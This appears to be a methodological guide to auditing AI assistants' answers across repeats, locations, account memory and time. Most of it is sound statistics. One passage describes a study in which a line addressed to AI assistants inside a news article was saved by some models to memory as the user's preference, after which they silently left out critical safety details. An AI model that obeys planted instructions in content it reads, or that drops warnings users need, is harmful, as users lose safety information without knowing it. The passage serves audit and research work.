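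When an audit repeats questions, the computer should draw whole questions, each with all its answers. Drawing single answers would treat repeats as new questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this rule for paraphrases.

### Are 15 to 25 repeats enough?

Based on preliminary research, Metaxa and Engler recommend that an auditor repeat a prompt 15 to 25 times "to get a reliable result". They don't define a reliable result. That many repetitions is good for some purposes but wasteful for others.

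Repeating each question is a wasteful way to estimate an overall error rate. Asking each of the 100 questions in the invented audit 20 times gives a standard error of 3.2 points, while asking 2,000 different questions once each would give 0.8 points.

Repeating every question can also take too long. Metaxa's own monitoring system, AI Watchman, tests language models on 3,121 Wikipedia texts, and Dai and colleagues report that each round takes about ten days. At that speed, running every test 15 times would take five months, and the models might change in that time.

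Repeating a question is much more useful when the claim is about that question alone. With no average over questions, only repeats can reduce the uncertainty. If the question fails with probability *p* and is asked *K* times, the standard error of its measured failure rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*).

| True failure rate | Standard error, 15 repeats | Standard error, 25 repeats | Chance of seeing no error, 15 repeats | Chance of seeing no error, 25 repeats |
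|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 points | 2.8 points | 74% | 60% |
| 10% | 7.7 points | 6.0 points | 21% | 7% |
| 50% | 12.9 points | 10.0 points | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With 15 to 25 repeats, an auditor can tell a question that usually fails from one that rarely does, but cannot reliably tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. An error that occurs 2% of the time will often not appear at all, so 25 repeats without a failure are weak evidence that an answer is safe.

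Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, found similar numbers in a study of the brands that chatbots recommend. In simulations of a single prompt under two conditions, five runs per condition had less than a 20% chance of detecting a large difference in the number of brands. The chance reached 80%, a common target, at 15 to 25 runs.

In a set of 250 questions put to three models, by contrast, about 84% of the variation lay between combinations of model and question, and 16% between repeats. One or two runs were enough to tell the combinations apart reliably. Żatuchin recommends running a pilot and then applying a simple rule, which in the notation used here is *K* = 4*W*/*B*. For the invented audit, the rule gives about one run per question.

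Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, whose commercial product uses the method, and all the data come from the same research group's earlier studies. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the analysis behind them had used synthetic data in place of the real results.

### Why an hour of repeats can mislead about a week

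Asking a question twenty times in one hour shows only how the answers vary within that hour. The repeats share the same version of the index, probably the same model and instructions, and a similar server load. If any of these changes on Thursday, repeats from Monday afternoon won't reflect the change.

Even a fixed model's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), researchers gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from early August to the end of October 2025. The average score was 0.632, and weekly averages stayed close to it. But scores varied noticeably between days of the week, and the pattern over the day also depended on the weekday. The study tested one model on one task through an API, so the pattern may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests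 that an auditor who always tests on Monday morning could get a biased result.

Assistants that search the web have more reasons to vary. On the first day of Sielinski's study, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with a bootstrap interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. On the other eight days it received almost none, and its nine-day average was 0.5%. Because the interval was calculated only from the first day's data, it accounted for chance differences among that day's answers but not for differences between days.

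Comparing answers collected only a short time apart can also miss gradual change. Sielinski compared daily rankings of the websites that Gemini cited about bird feeders. The correlation between consecutive days averaged 0.87, but the correlation between the first and ninth days was only 0.69.

For a single question, the variance formula needs a term for days. If the auditor collects *K* answers on each of *D* days, and daily failure rates have a variance of *V*, then:

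variance = *V*/*D* + *W*/(*DK*)

Here *W* is the average variance within a day. Extra repeats on the same day reduce only the second term, as extra repeats of the same question did in the earlier formula.

Suppose an assistant retrieves an outdated page on three days of the week and gives the wrong deadline in 70% of its answers on those days, but never on the other four. Its average error rate for the week is 30%. An auditor who asks 21 times on one afternoon will find a rate of about 70% or zero, depending on the day. Spreading the 21 requests over the week, three a day, gives an estimate centred on 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

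An auditor with 1,000 requests a week could therefore use 210 of them to ask ten especially important questions three times a day, and the other 790 to ask different questions once each. The auditor should send those 790 in random order across the week, at varying times of day. If they resembled the questions in the invented audit, the overall error rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

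## How does the user's location change the answer?

An auditor who repeats a question all week from one office in Boise learns only what the assistant tells people in the location it infers for that office, which may not be Boise. Correct answers often differ between places. For example, voters in Idaho and Florida may have different registration deadlines. The auditor therefore has to test whether answers differ between places by more than the noise floor, and then mark each answer against the key for its location.

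### Paired requests in web search

The method for separating the effect of location from noise comes from studies of Google Search. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, created 11 Google accounts and ran the same 120 searches from each, every day for a week. They routed the accounts through computers in ten US states. Two accounts used the same computer in Massachusetts and were otherwise identical, so any difference between their results had to be noise.

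The results from other states had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.91 with the Massachusetts results. Turning one list into the other took about two changes, such as replacing or swapping a result. Both differences clearly exceeded the noise.

The researchers also removed several sources of noise in advance. All the accounts ran each search at the same moment and used the same Google data centre. They waited 11 minutes between searches because one search could affect the next. For example, when someone in Boston searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", Google added results about Hawaii to those about the Boston shop. An auditor of AI assistants has the same reason to start a new conversation for every question, since the assistant can treat a place mentioned earlier as the user's location.

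In a separate test, 200 real users ran searches alongside new accounts with almost no history. On average, results differed 11.7 percentage points more often between a user and a new account than between two new accounts. All the searches reached Google from one network address, but some users got listings for shops in other places. Google must have had other information about their location, so fixing the network address did not fully control for it.

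In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues studied how the effect grows with distance. They gave the mobile version of Google Search false GPS coordinates for 59 places: 22 US states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts in one Ohio county, about a mile apart. For each place, they sent every search twice at the same moment, so each request had its own control. To check that Google was using the coordinates, they sent searches with the same coordinates from 50 computers across the US, and 94% of the results were identical.

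The study's 240 searches covered local services, politicians and controversial topics. For local searches such as "bank" or "hospital", 18–34% of results depended on the place after the researchers subtracted the noise, and the share rose with distance. Results about politicians and controversial topics differed by barely more than the noise. Local searches were also the noisiest, and two identical requests from the same place often returned substantially different pages. Without these paired requests to measure the noise, the researchers would have overstated the effect of location, especially for local searches.

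### ChatGPT and Gemini respond to different signals

In October 2026, Chen and Koudas applied the twin design to AI assistants in *Location, Location, Generation*. They wrote 300 questions that don't name a place. A third ask for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a third have answers that depend on the user's location ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a third are not local ("best robot vacuum").

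Chen and Koudas varied two kinds of location. Software includes a declared location, such as "Boise, Idaho", in the request. A system infers a network location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

They first asked ChatGPT every question with each of 19 declared locations (15 US cities, London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin) and with no location. They asked each question both as written and with an instruction to search the web, and sent every request twice, which produced 24,000 answers.

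They then questioned ChatGPT and Gemini without declaring a location, using five network locations: their own connection in Canada and VPN servers in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A VPN routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. They repeated the Canadian session three days later to check for changes over time. This part added 7,200 answers, for a total of 31,200.

To measure the effect of place, they calculated a localisation index for each question and averaged it over the questions:

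localisation index = average overlap between twins − average overlap between places

The index is the overlap between answers to twins (two identical requests) minus the overlap between answers to requests with different declared locations. Overlap here is the Jaccard overlap of the websites the answers cite or the businesses they recommend. An index of 0 means changing the location has no effect beyond noise. For near-me questions, ChatGPT's answers to twins shared 23% of the names they recommended, while its answers to requests with different declared locations shared 4%, so the index is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19.

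This index is large relative to its maximum possible value, the overlap between twins, which was only 0.23. Changing the place removed more than four-fifths of what two identical requests had in common. An assistant with a higher index is not necessarily more sensitive to location, because its answers may just be more consistent. Auditors should therefore publish both overlaps alongside the index.

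For cited websites, the index was as follows:

| Locations compared | Near me | Place-dependent | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two declared US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared cities in two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, networks in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, networks in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's answers through its API varied with the declared city but not with the network's location. Gemini's answers varied with the network's country, while declared coordinates had no effect in a pilot. Its answers did not vary between places within a country, and its index between New York and Los Angeles was 0.00.

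Gemini's sources changed with the country even for questions that had nothing to do with place. Its recommendations also changed. When Chen and Koudas asked which store has the cheapest groceries, Gemini recommended Aldi, Lidl and Tesco from the British network and Aldi, Coles and Woolworths from the Australian one. Changes over time don't explain the differences, because the two Canadian sessions had an index of 0.05 at most.

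The results on public services are probably the most relevant to an election audit. Among place-dependent questions, ChatGPT's sources on this topic differed most between US cities (0.57), because the answers cited each state's government websites. They differed least on telecoms (0.02), where national sources were enough. Each figure comes from only ten questions, so both are rough.

### How a place gets into an answer

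The model can include a location in its search queries, or the search engine can adjust its results to a location it receives separately. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's answers depended on both. ChatGPT included the declared location in all its searches for near-me questions and in 48% of its searches for place-dependent questions. For example, when asked about "credit unions in my area" with New York as the declared location, it searched for "credit unions near New York NY".

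The search engine also localised results by itself. When neither answer's queries named a place, the index for the two answers' sources was still 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.25). For a user in Boise who asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited a university in neighbouring Oregon. The index rose to 0.37 when both answers' queries named the place, but the wording may not explain the whole increase, because the model probably names the place most often when the question depends on it most.

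An auditor can make the same distinction through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the response usually lists the model's search queries, and the auditor can also request every source the model consulted. If an answer gives a Boise user another state's deadline, the queries may show whether the model searched for the wrong place or searched for Boise but used the wrong page.

Telling a model the user's location can change its answer even when it doesn't search. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to place and told them which of 193 countries the user was in. For the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, the share of answers that mentioned the country rose from 0.04% without this information to 31.7% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share with it was between 3.8% and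 16%, depending on how the researchers supplied the country. Another model, asked for a metaphor about time by a user in Kiribati, wrote about a tide in Kiribati. Such additions are mostly harmless, but an auditor who compares only sources will miss them.

### When the auditor gives no location

A request without a location isn't always neutral. When Chen and Koudas declared no location, ChatGPT answered 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a ZIP code or city, compared with 4% when they declared a location. When it did search without a declared location, its sources looked like those for a user somewhere in the United States.

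In *Models are told the user is in the USA when using the web tool* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that when they turned on web search in the API without setting a location, the model received a message placing the user in the United States. Sending an empty location setting removed the message. OpenAI's Agents API has a different default. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Web search*, search in that product receives no location unless the developer provides one. If a newsroom in London asked about British rules without setting a location, one OpenAI interface could therefore place it in the United States, while the other would give the search no location.

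Leaving out the user's location is safer than writing "Unknown" in the location field. With Llama 3.1-8B, Col and Chan found stray references to place in 0.04% of answers when they left out the location, and in 0.5% to 2.9% when they wrote "Unknown". Models often treated the word as a place name and wrote about "Unknown locals". Before collecting data, the auditor can ask the assistant several times what country the user is in, to check whether it has been given a location.

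### How many places are enough?

ChatGPT's recommendations in one city are a poor guide to what it recommends elsewhere. For near-me questions, Chen and Koudas found that 96% of the businesses recommended across the 15 US cities appeared in only one of them. A single city's recommendations included 9% of all the businesses, five cities' included 36% and ten cities' included 69%. These figures are close to the roughly 7%, 33% and 67% that would result if the cities' lists were equally long and had no businesses in common.

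Requests from a single city miss some recommendations because identical requests can produce different names. Even for questions that were not local, requests from one city captured only 19% of the recommendations, and requests from five captured 53%. An auditor of local recommendations therefore needs to repeat requests and send them from many places.

A nearby city was no better a substitute than a distant one. ChatGPT's index for near-me questions was almost the same for US cities under 1,000 km apart (0.13) as for those over 3,000 km apart (0.14). But the closest two cities were 293 km apart, so the audit can't show whether neighbouring towns get the same answers. Google's results in 2015 did differ more as distance increased, so the effect of distance is worth testing for each product.

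The number of places an auditor sends requests from should depend on the claim. To estimate how often an assistant misinforms Ohio voters about where to vote, an auditor could draw a random sample of the state's counties, giving larger counties a higher chance of selection. If the claim is about one county's polling places, all the requests should come from that county. For Gemini's API, Chen and Koudas consider one network location per country sufficient.

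### A protocol for testing location

The following steps combine the controls from the web-search studies with what Chen and Koudas learned about AI assistants.

1. Identify which signal the system uses. Choose a few questions with different answers in two places, such as Boise and London, and try all four combinations of declared and network location. If the answers follow the declared location whatever the network, that is the signal to vary. A company's documentation is not enough to settle this. Google's cloud documentation describes how developers can localise search results with coordinates, although coordinates had no effect in Chen and Koudas's pilot. On Google's results page, a note at the bottom shows the source of the location, such as the device or the internet address, according to Google's help page.

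2. Fix both the declared and the network location for every request, including the one that seems to have no effect, because the company may start to use it. On a website or app, also control the device's location and any saved home address. Start each session with a clean browser, since Google can keep a device's last location in a cookie for six hours.

3. Send twins from every place at the same moment. An audit of 50 questions in six places then needs 600 answers per wave. The twins supply the noise floor for each question and place, which matters because local questions can be much noisier than others.

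4. Interleave the places in time, so that an update doesn't look like an effect of location. Ask the first question from all six places within a few minutes, then move on to the next. Chen and Koudas tested their network locations in separate sessions, which is why they needed the second Canadian session.

5. Vary language separately from place. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit of answers before major elections, automated browsers in Poland used Polish and those in New York used English. This is a realistic imitation of local voters, but a difference between the two could come from the country or the language. To separate them, an auditor could ask every question in both English and Spanish from both Phoenix and Madrid.

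It also helps to ask some questions that name the place. The correct registration deadline for Ada County, Idaho, is the same whether the person asking is in Boise or Miami. If the assistant gets it right more often when asked from Boise than from Miami, and the gap is larger than the difference between the twins, the user's location is affecting an answer that should not depend on it.

### Is the request really coming from there?

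Many auditors use a VPN to test from places they can't visit, but websites often recognise VPN traffic and treat it differently. For *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026) visited popular websites from computers in five countries and through VPN servers in the same countries. Of the 1,157 sites they could reach from all five, 61% behaved differently over the VPN in at least one country, for example by loading different advertising scripts. The study did not test AI answers, but an assistant could also treat a data-centre address differently from a home one. Chen and Koudas suggest that Gemini may localise more finely for home users than it did for their VPN servers.

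A VPN server may not be where its provider says it is. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, checked 221 addresses from four VPN providers. They looked up each address in a location database, then measured how quickly it responded to a computer in the same city. A reply in under a millisecond must come from fairly close by, because signals take time to travel. They discarded the data collected through the 48 addresses that failed one of the two checks.

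Singh and colleagues also found that different providers in one country led to different servers and sometimes to different conclusions, so auditors should use the same provider everywhere if they can. The audit of political bias had to add a second provider because the first had little coverage in Republican-leaning counties. When providers vary by area like this, auditors could mistake a difference between providers for a difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

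An auditor can get answers for the wrong location even when the server is in the right one. Hannak and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and Google gave nine of them British results, probably because of an error in a location database. The auditor should therefore check both where the server is and which location the answers appear to be for.

### From the API to the app

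Chen and Koudas ran their main tests on small models. They repeated part of the ChatGPT test with the full-size GPT-5.4, using 60 questions and six locations, and it localised its answers at least as strongly as the small model did. The index for non-local questions was 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the small model on the same questions. They did not repeat the Gemini test with a full-size model, and all 300 questions were in English.

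The larger problem for an auditor is that these tests used APIs, and the ChatGPT app uses location differently. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the app may estimate the user's location from the IP address and include it in a search. For example, if a user in the San Francisco area asks for nearby restaurants, the app might search for "top restaurants San Francisco". Users can also share their device's location, which is off by default, and ChatGPT may use a place from its saved memories. The finding that ChatGPT ignores the network should therefore not be applied to the app. The difference makes sense because an API request often comes from a company's server, not the user's own connection.

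The Gemini app can use the device and the home or work address in the user's account, as well as the IP address, to estimate the user's general area (Google, 2026). An auditor who wants to know what answers people in Boise get from the app should collect at least some of them on a phone in Boise, over an ordinary home or mobile connection.

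## How do the account, its memory and its history change the answer?

Two people in the same house can ask ChatGPT the same question at the same moment and get different answers because their accounts hold different information about them. An auditor can switch off most of this personalisation and test a clean account. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but they represent few regular users. To measure the effect of personalisation, the auditor has to compare accounts that differ only in their history, or recruit people to ask the questions from their own accounts.

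### What an account holds

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories (notes about the user), past chats, the user's custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant details only when they are likely to improve an answer. It can also use them in its web searches, so if a user mentions their home town in March, that can change which pages ChatGPT retrieves in October.

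Claude saves notes on individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, it can also search earlier conversations. Gemini can use past chats and the user's standing instructions. Google says that in March 2026, paying users in the US could also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history.

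Memory is on by default in personal Claude accounts, but some defaults vary by region. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google left out Europe when it began to extend Gemini's memory of past chats to free users in February 2026. An auditor who compares answers from Berlin and Boise should set memory the same way in both, or a difference in defaults could look like an effect of location.

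The subscription plan can also affect the answer, because it can determine which model and memory features the account gets. No setting removes this effect, so the auditor needs an account on each plan the audit is meant to cover.

### Switching personalisation off

All three assistants let the user switch personalisation off for a single chat, but they differ in what happens to that chat afterwards.

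| Assistant | How to switch personalisation off for one chat | Can the chat influence later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" before the first message | No, unless the user saves it |
| Claude | Turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu before the first message | Not through memory, but chat search can find it |
| Gemini | Turn off Personal Intelligence in the Tools menu | Yes; only a temporary chat prevents this |

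Auditors can also choose a "Personalized" temporary chat from ChatGPT's menu, which can use existing memories and custom instructions without adding to them, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck found both options on a free account in Germany in late August 2026, although OpenAI's release notes had named only paid plans, so auditors should check the menus on their own accounts rather than rely on the documentation.

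Switching memory off for a whole account leaves the stored data in place. ChatGPT keeps past chats and may create new memories from them if the user switches memory on again. In Claude, "Pause" keeps the existing notes, while "Reset" permanently deletes them. A new account is the safest choice for a clean baseline.

Some personalisation remains whatever settings the user chooses. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's safety features may still use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Google says that Search still uses location, language, device type and current searches after the user turns off personalised recommendations. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, Search may also infer a general location from past searches when it has no current one, so an old search history can spoil a test of how location affects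 the answers.

### Questions from 800 real accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US. Each pasted 13 questions into their own account and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the questions through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as stateless requests, which contain no information about any user.

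Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. For the question about which companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers in real accounts. An auditor who used only the API would have wrongly concluded that nearly everyone who asks this question is recommended Tesla.

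A question about the user's tastes invites personalisation, so this variety is not a sign of error. Two of the other questions, both from the college medicine part of a standard knowledge test, had a correct answer. Real accounts gave a wider spread of answers to these than stateless requests did, and on one question they gave all four available choices. But the researchers had deliberately picked test questions on which even the stateless answers varied, so the result shows that factual answers can vary between accounts, not how often they do.

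The real accounts also differed from the API in ways other than memory, because the participants used websites and lived in different places. The survey told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, so their accounts may have been more personalised than usual. Each participant asked each question only once, so the study can't show how much the answers would have varied within one account.

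Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey did not finish it, some because they didn't want to create a chatbot account or log in to one. The researchers checked 32 working links to participants' chats and found earlier conversation in four of them, although participants were supposed to start a new chat each time.

Both models are old as of December 2026, and memory systems have changed since. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. The same history could therefore have a stronger effect now.

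ChatGPT's temporary chats make a better version of this study possible. Each participant could ask every question four times at once, twice in personalised chats and twice in unpersonalised ones. The person, place, website and plan would stay the same, and differences within each matching pair would show the noise floor, which is how much answers vary by chance.

### Can sock puppets stand in for real users?

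Recruiting hundreds of people for every wave would be expensive, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tested three kinds of sock puppet. All three added text about an imaginary user to an API request:

- The history method put a randomly chosen conversation from the WildChat collection before the question.
- The retrieval method put a WildChat conversation on a similar subject before the question.
- The profile method described the user in a few sentences, for example as a retired person with eight grandchildren who stays active.

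On the recommendation questions, the history and retrieval methods produced less varied answers than the real accounts got. The profile method came closest but tended to produce more variety than real users got. On the medical questions, the real accounts got more varied answers than any of the sock puppets did.

A chatbot could recommend as many different companies to a set of sock-puppet profiles as it does to real accounts, but not the same companies. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest using their data from real users to calibrate sock puppets, which would mean comparing which companies are recommended as well as how many.

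The researchers then gave 514 knowledge questions to ten simulated users of each kind. On 23% of the questions, the history method produced at least one answer from GPT-4o mini that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Another ten stateless runs would also have produced some new answers, so the 23% overstates the effect of history.

### Does memory make answers worse?

Stored preferences can remove important information from an answer without making any sentence in it false. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday questions, each with a list of details that could protect the user or change their decision. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer warns about carbon monoxide. Cahyono kept the question and the facts about the user the same and changed only what else the model's memory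 contained. Two model judges graded 200 answers from each model in each condition, and a detail counted as missing only if both judged it absent.

| Model | Critical detail missing, no stored preference | Critical detail missing, memory includes "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
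| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the preference stored, 78–96% of the incomplete answers, depending on the model, gave no sign that anything was missing. An auditor who marks only false statements would overlook these omissions.

The largest effect came from a preference that the user had never expressed. The user asked for a summary of a news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek always saved that line to memory as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings. Afterward, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out critical details, compared with 21% and 7% when the article didn't contain the line. Claude Haiku's and GPT-6 Luna's answers did not change, but Haiku never saved the preference and Luna rarely did, so this result doesn't show whether a saved preference would have changed their answers.

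Other kinds of memory had weaker effects. A note that the user was anxious and bad with numbers clearly increased omissions in three models, but not in GLM or Luna. When the models wrote such notes themselves after a remark in an earlier chat, omissions rose in four of the five models compared with having no earlier chat. Compared with having the same chat without the remark, the rise was clear only for DeepSeek. A control account therefore needs a history as similar as possible to that of the account under test.

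Cahyono put the notes into the system prompt through an API, so the rates may differ in the apps. The two judges agreed only moderately on individual details, with a kappa of 0.63.

The evidence that history makes answers false comes from a more artificial test. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models factual questions along with the chat histories of simulated users. They chose questions on topics similar to those in a user's earlier chats, but whose answers were not in the chats. Across four ways of supplying the history, the models answered 9% to 40% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 58% to 86% when the researchers' software removed the influence of the history wherever it seemed to distort the facts.

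The wording of the requests probably explains part of the poor accuracy, because it told the models to answer from a history that didn't contain the answer. In a second test, larger models taught facts to small ones, and the small models scored 10.5% lower on average when their teacher had a user's history. But the history may not be the cause, because Sun and colleagues told the teachers with a history to be concise and the others to explain step by step. Neither test can show how often a real account's history leads to a wrong fact.

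*Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of the user instead of memory. The researchers asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request 100 times and described the user with a different age, sex, occupation and background each time. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. The models' averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, and answers about the job market varied most.

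Without repeated runs for the same persona, there is no way to tell how much the answers vary by chance, and all of this variation could have occurred with no persona at all. Two different lists can also both be correct, because there are many true facts about the job market. The researchers did not check the facts, and their similarity measure would probably miss a wrong date, because two sentences that differ only in the date would score as very similar.

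### What donated records contain

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT records of 80 donors and found 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without the user explicitly asking it to. Most entries reflected what the user had written, but some went beyond it. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" became a note that the user likes Nirvana.

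Consent is difficult because donors may not know what the file contains. In this sample, 28% of entries included personal data, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. Chats can also contain details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Researchers should let donors read the file and remove entries before they submit it.

The donors were also heavier users than most, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so their accounts probably hold more memories than average. Of the donors, 72.5% were men and about two-thirds were under 35.

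Donated records cannot show what ChatGPT would have told the same person with memory off. But an auditor can use them to make sock puppets more realistic, by giving them the typical number and kind of memories without copying anyone's details.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean account, with no history and memory off | The answer without personalisation | What regular users see |
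| Seeded account, with a history written by the auditor | Whether a particular history changes the answer | How many users have such a history |
| Field evaluation, with users asking from their own accounts | The range of answers that real users get | Which part of an account causes a difference, unless each user also asks without personalisation |
| Donated records | What the assistant stores and what it has told real people | How a different history would have changed the answer |

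A clean account is the most practical choice for regular waves because the auditor can recreate it each time. Before claiming that the results apply to regular users, the auditor should run at least one field evaluation. If the field results differ from those of the clean account, seeded accounts can help find the cause.

### Two histories and two questions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a stored preference for short answers makes ChatGPT leave out details about voting. The auditor opens 20 accounts and has the same chat about cooking on each. On ten accounts, chosen at random, the auditor asks ChatGPT to remember that the user prefers short, simple answers. On the other ten, the auditor asks it to remember that the user prefers metric units. With ten accounts in each group, the auditor is less likely to mistake an experiment OpenAI is running on one account for an effect of memory.

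The auditor then checks that each account has saved its note. This check matters even more with other assistants. Claude, for example, does not store political views by default, so two accounts with opposite political histories may both have empty memories.

Each account asks when voter registration closes and what happens if the signature on a postal ballot doesn't match. It sends each question as two pairs of twins, in personalised temporary chats. This gives 40 answers for each combination of history and question, or 160 in total. The results below are invented, and two answers disagree if only one is complete.

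| | Registration deadline | Mismatched signature |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers, metric units | 10% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers, short answers | 10% | 60% |
| Twins that disagree | 18% | 40% |
| Answers from different histories that disagree | 18% | 56% |

The preference for short answers triples the share of incomplete answers about signatures, an increase of 40 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 20 to 60 points if accounts with the same history behave alike. If they don't, the auditor should calculate the interval from the accounts' averages. The deadline question shows no difference, but its interval extends 13 points either way, so a small effect is still possible.

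Answers from different histories disagree about signatures 56% of the time, but two answers from the same account also disagree 40% of the time. Memory therefore explains only 16 points of the disagreement, though an auditor who compared one answer from each history might attribute all of it to memory. On the deadline question, the two rates are equal, so all the disagreement is noise.

### When the audit enters the memory

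An audit can change the account it is testing, because the assistant may store the auditor's questions. After several waves of questions about voter registration, for example, the answers may come from an account whose memory describes a user unusually interested in that subject. In the records Dash and colleagues studied, the assistant turned a question about a passage by Schopenhauer into a note that the user was exploring his ideas. About 9% of the users' messages in these conversations triggered a memory entry. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected conversations with at least one entry, but an audit of 50 questions could still create several.

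Format instructions are a particular risk because a chatbot may save them to memory. In Cahyono's control runs, where the user asked only for a two-line summary of an article, GLM saved a note about brevity 45% of the time. An auditor who adds "answer in one sentence" to make grading easier could therefore cause the chatbot to omit information in later waves.

Contamination can also happen within minutes. Claude adds to its memory during a chat, and the next conversation can use what it added, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If the auditor asks about Harrison County, West Virginia, and then asks "where do I vote?" in a new conversation, the second answer may assume the same county. Starting a new conversation for each question is enough to prevent this only when memory is off.

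ChatGPT's personalised temporary chats avoid most of this problem, as long as nobody saves them. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude's incognito chats also leave nothing in its memory or chat history. Before using incognito chats to test a seeded account, the auditor should check that they can still draw on the notes already in memory.

If the test requires ordinary chats, the auditor can create a new set of accounts with the same histories for each wave. Cleaning old accounts is less reliable because deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the memories that came from it, and OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to take effect. ChatGPT's memory summary can also omit details, so old memories may remain even if the summary doesn't show them.

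An auditor who has to reuse accounts should shuffle the questions, save a copy of the memory page before and after each wave, and run a few new accounts with the same history alongside the old ones. If answers from the old and new accounts differ more than answers from twin accounts do, the earlier questions have probably affected the results.

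## How can an auditor tell that answers have changed over time?

An assistant's answers have changed if two waves differ by more than the noise floor and the audit itself stayed the same. A reworded question, a new grader or a batch of failed requests can change the measured error rate as much as a new model can. Some widely reported changes in AI assistants are partly the result of such differences in the audit.

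### How long to wait between waves

An audit can miss a change that lasts less time than the interval between waves. If an assistant gives a wrong registration deadline for three days, a short weekly wave has about a 43% chance of falling within those days, and a fortnightly wave about 21%. The interval also limits how precisely the auditor can date a change. With weekly waves, a new error may have begun at any time in the past seven days, and both a model update and a court ruling could have occurred in that time.

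The auditor should ask questions often enough to catch the shortest-lived error that would matter. In the month before an election, that might mean asking the ten most important questions every day and the rest once a week. After the election, asking once a month may be enough.

Recent audits have balanced frequency against cost in different ways. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Daily testing helps because, as the title suggests, an auditor who tested only on Sundays could report the opposite of one who tested only on Mondays.

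*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, by Sarah Cen and colleagues, covers 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The researchers sent most of their 12,000 questions nearly every day, and some once a week to save money. The project cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues' system for monitoring refusals, queries language models every two weeks because each round takes about ten days. A round costs about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that adding enough repeats to measure the noise could multiply that cost by a hundred.

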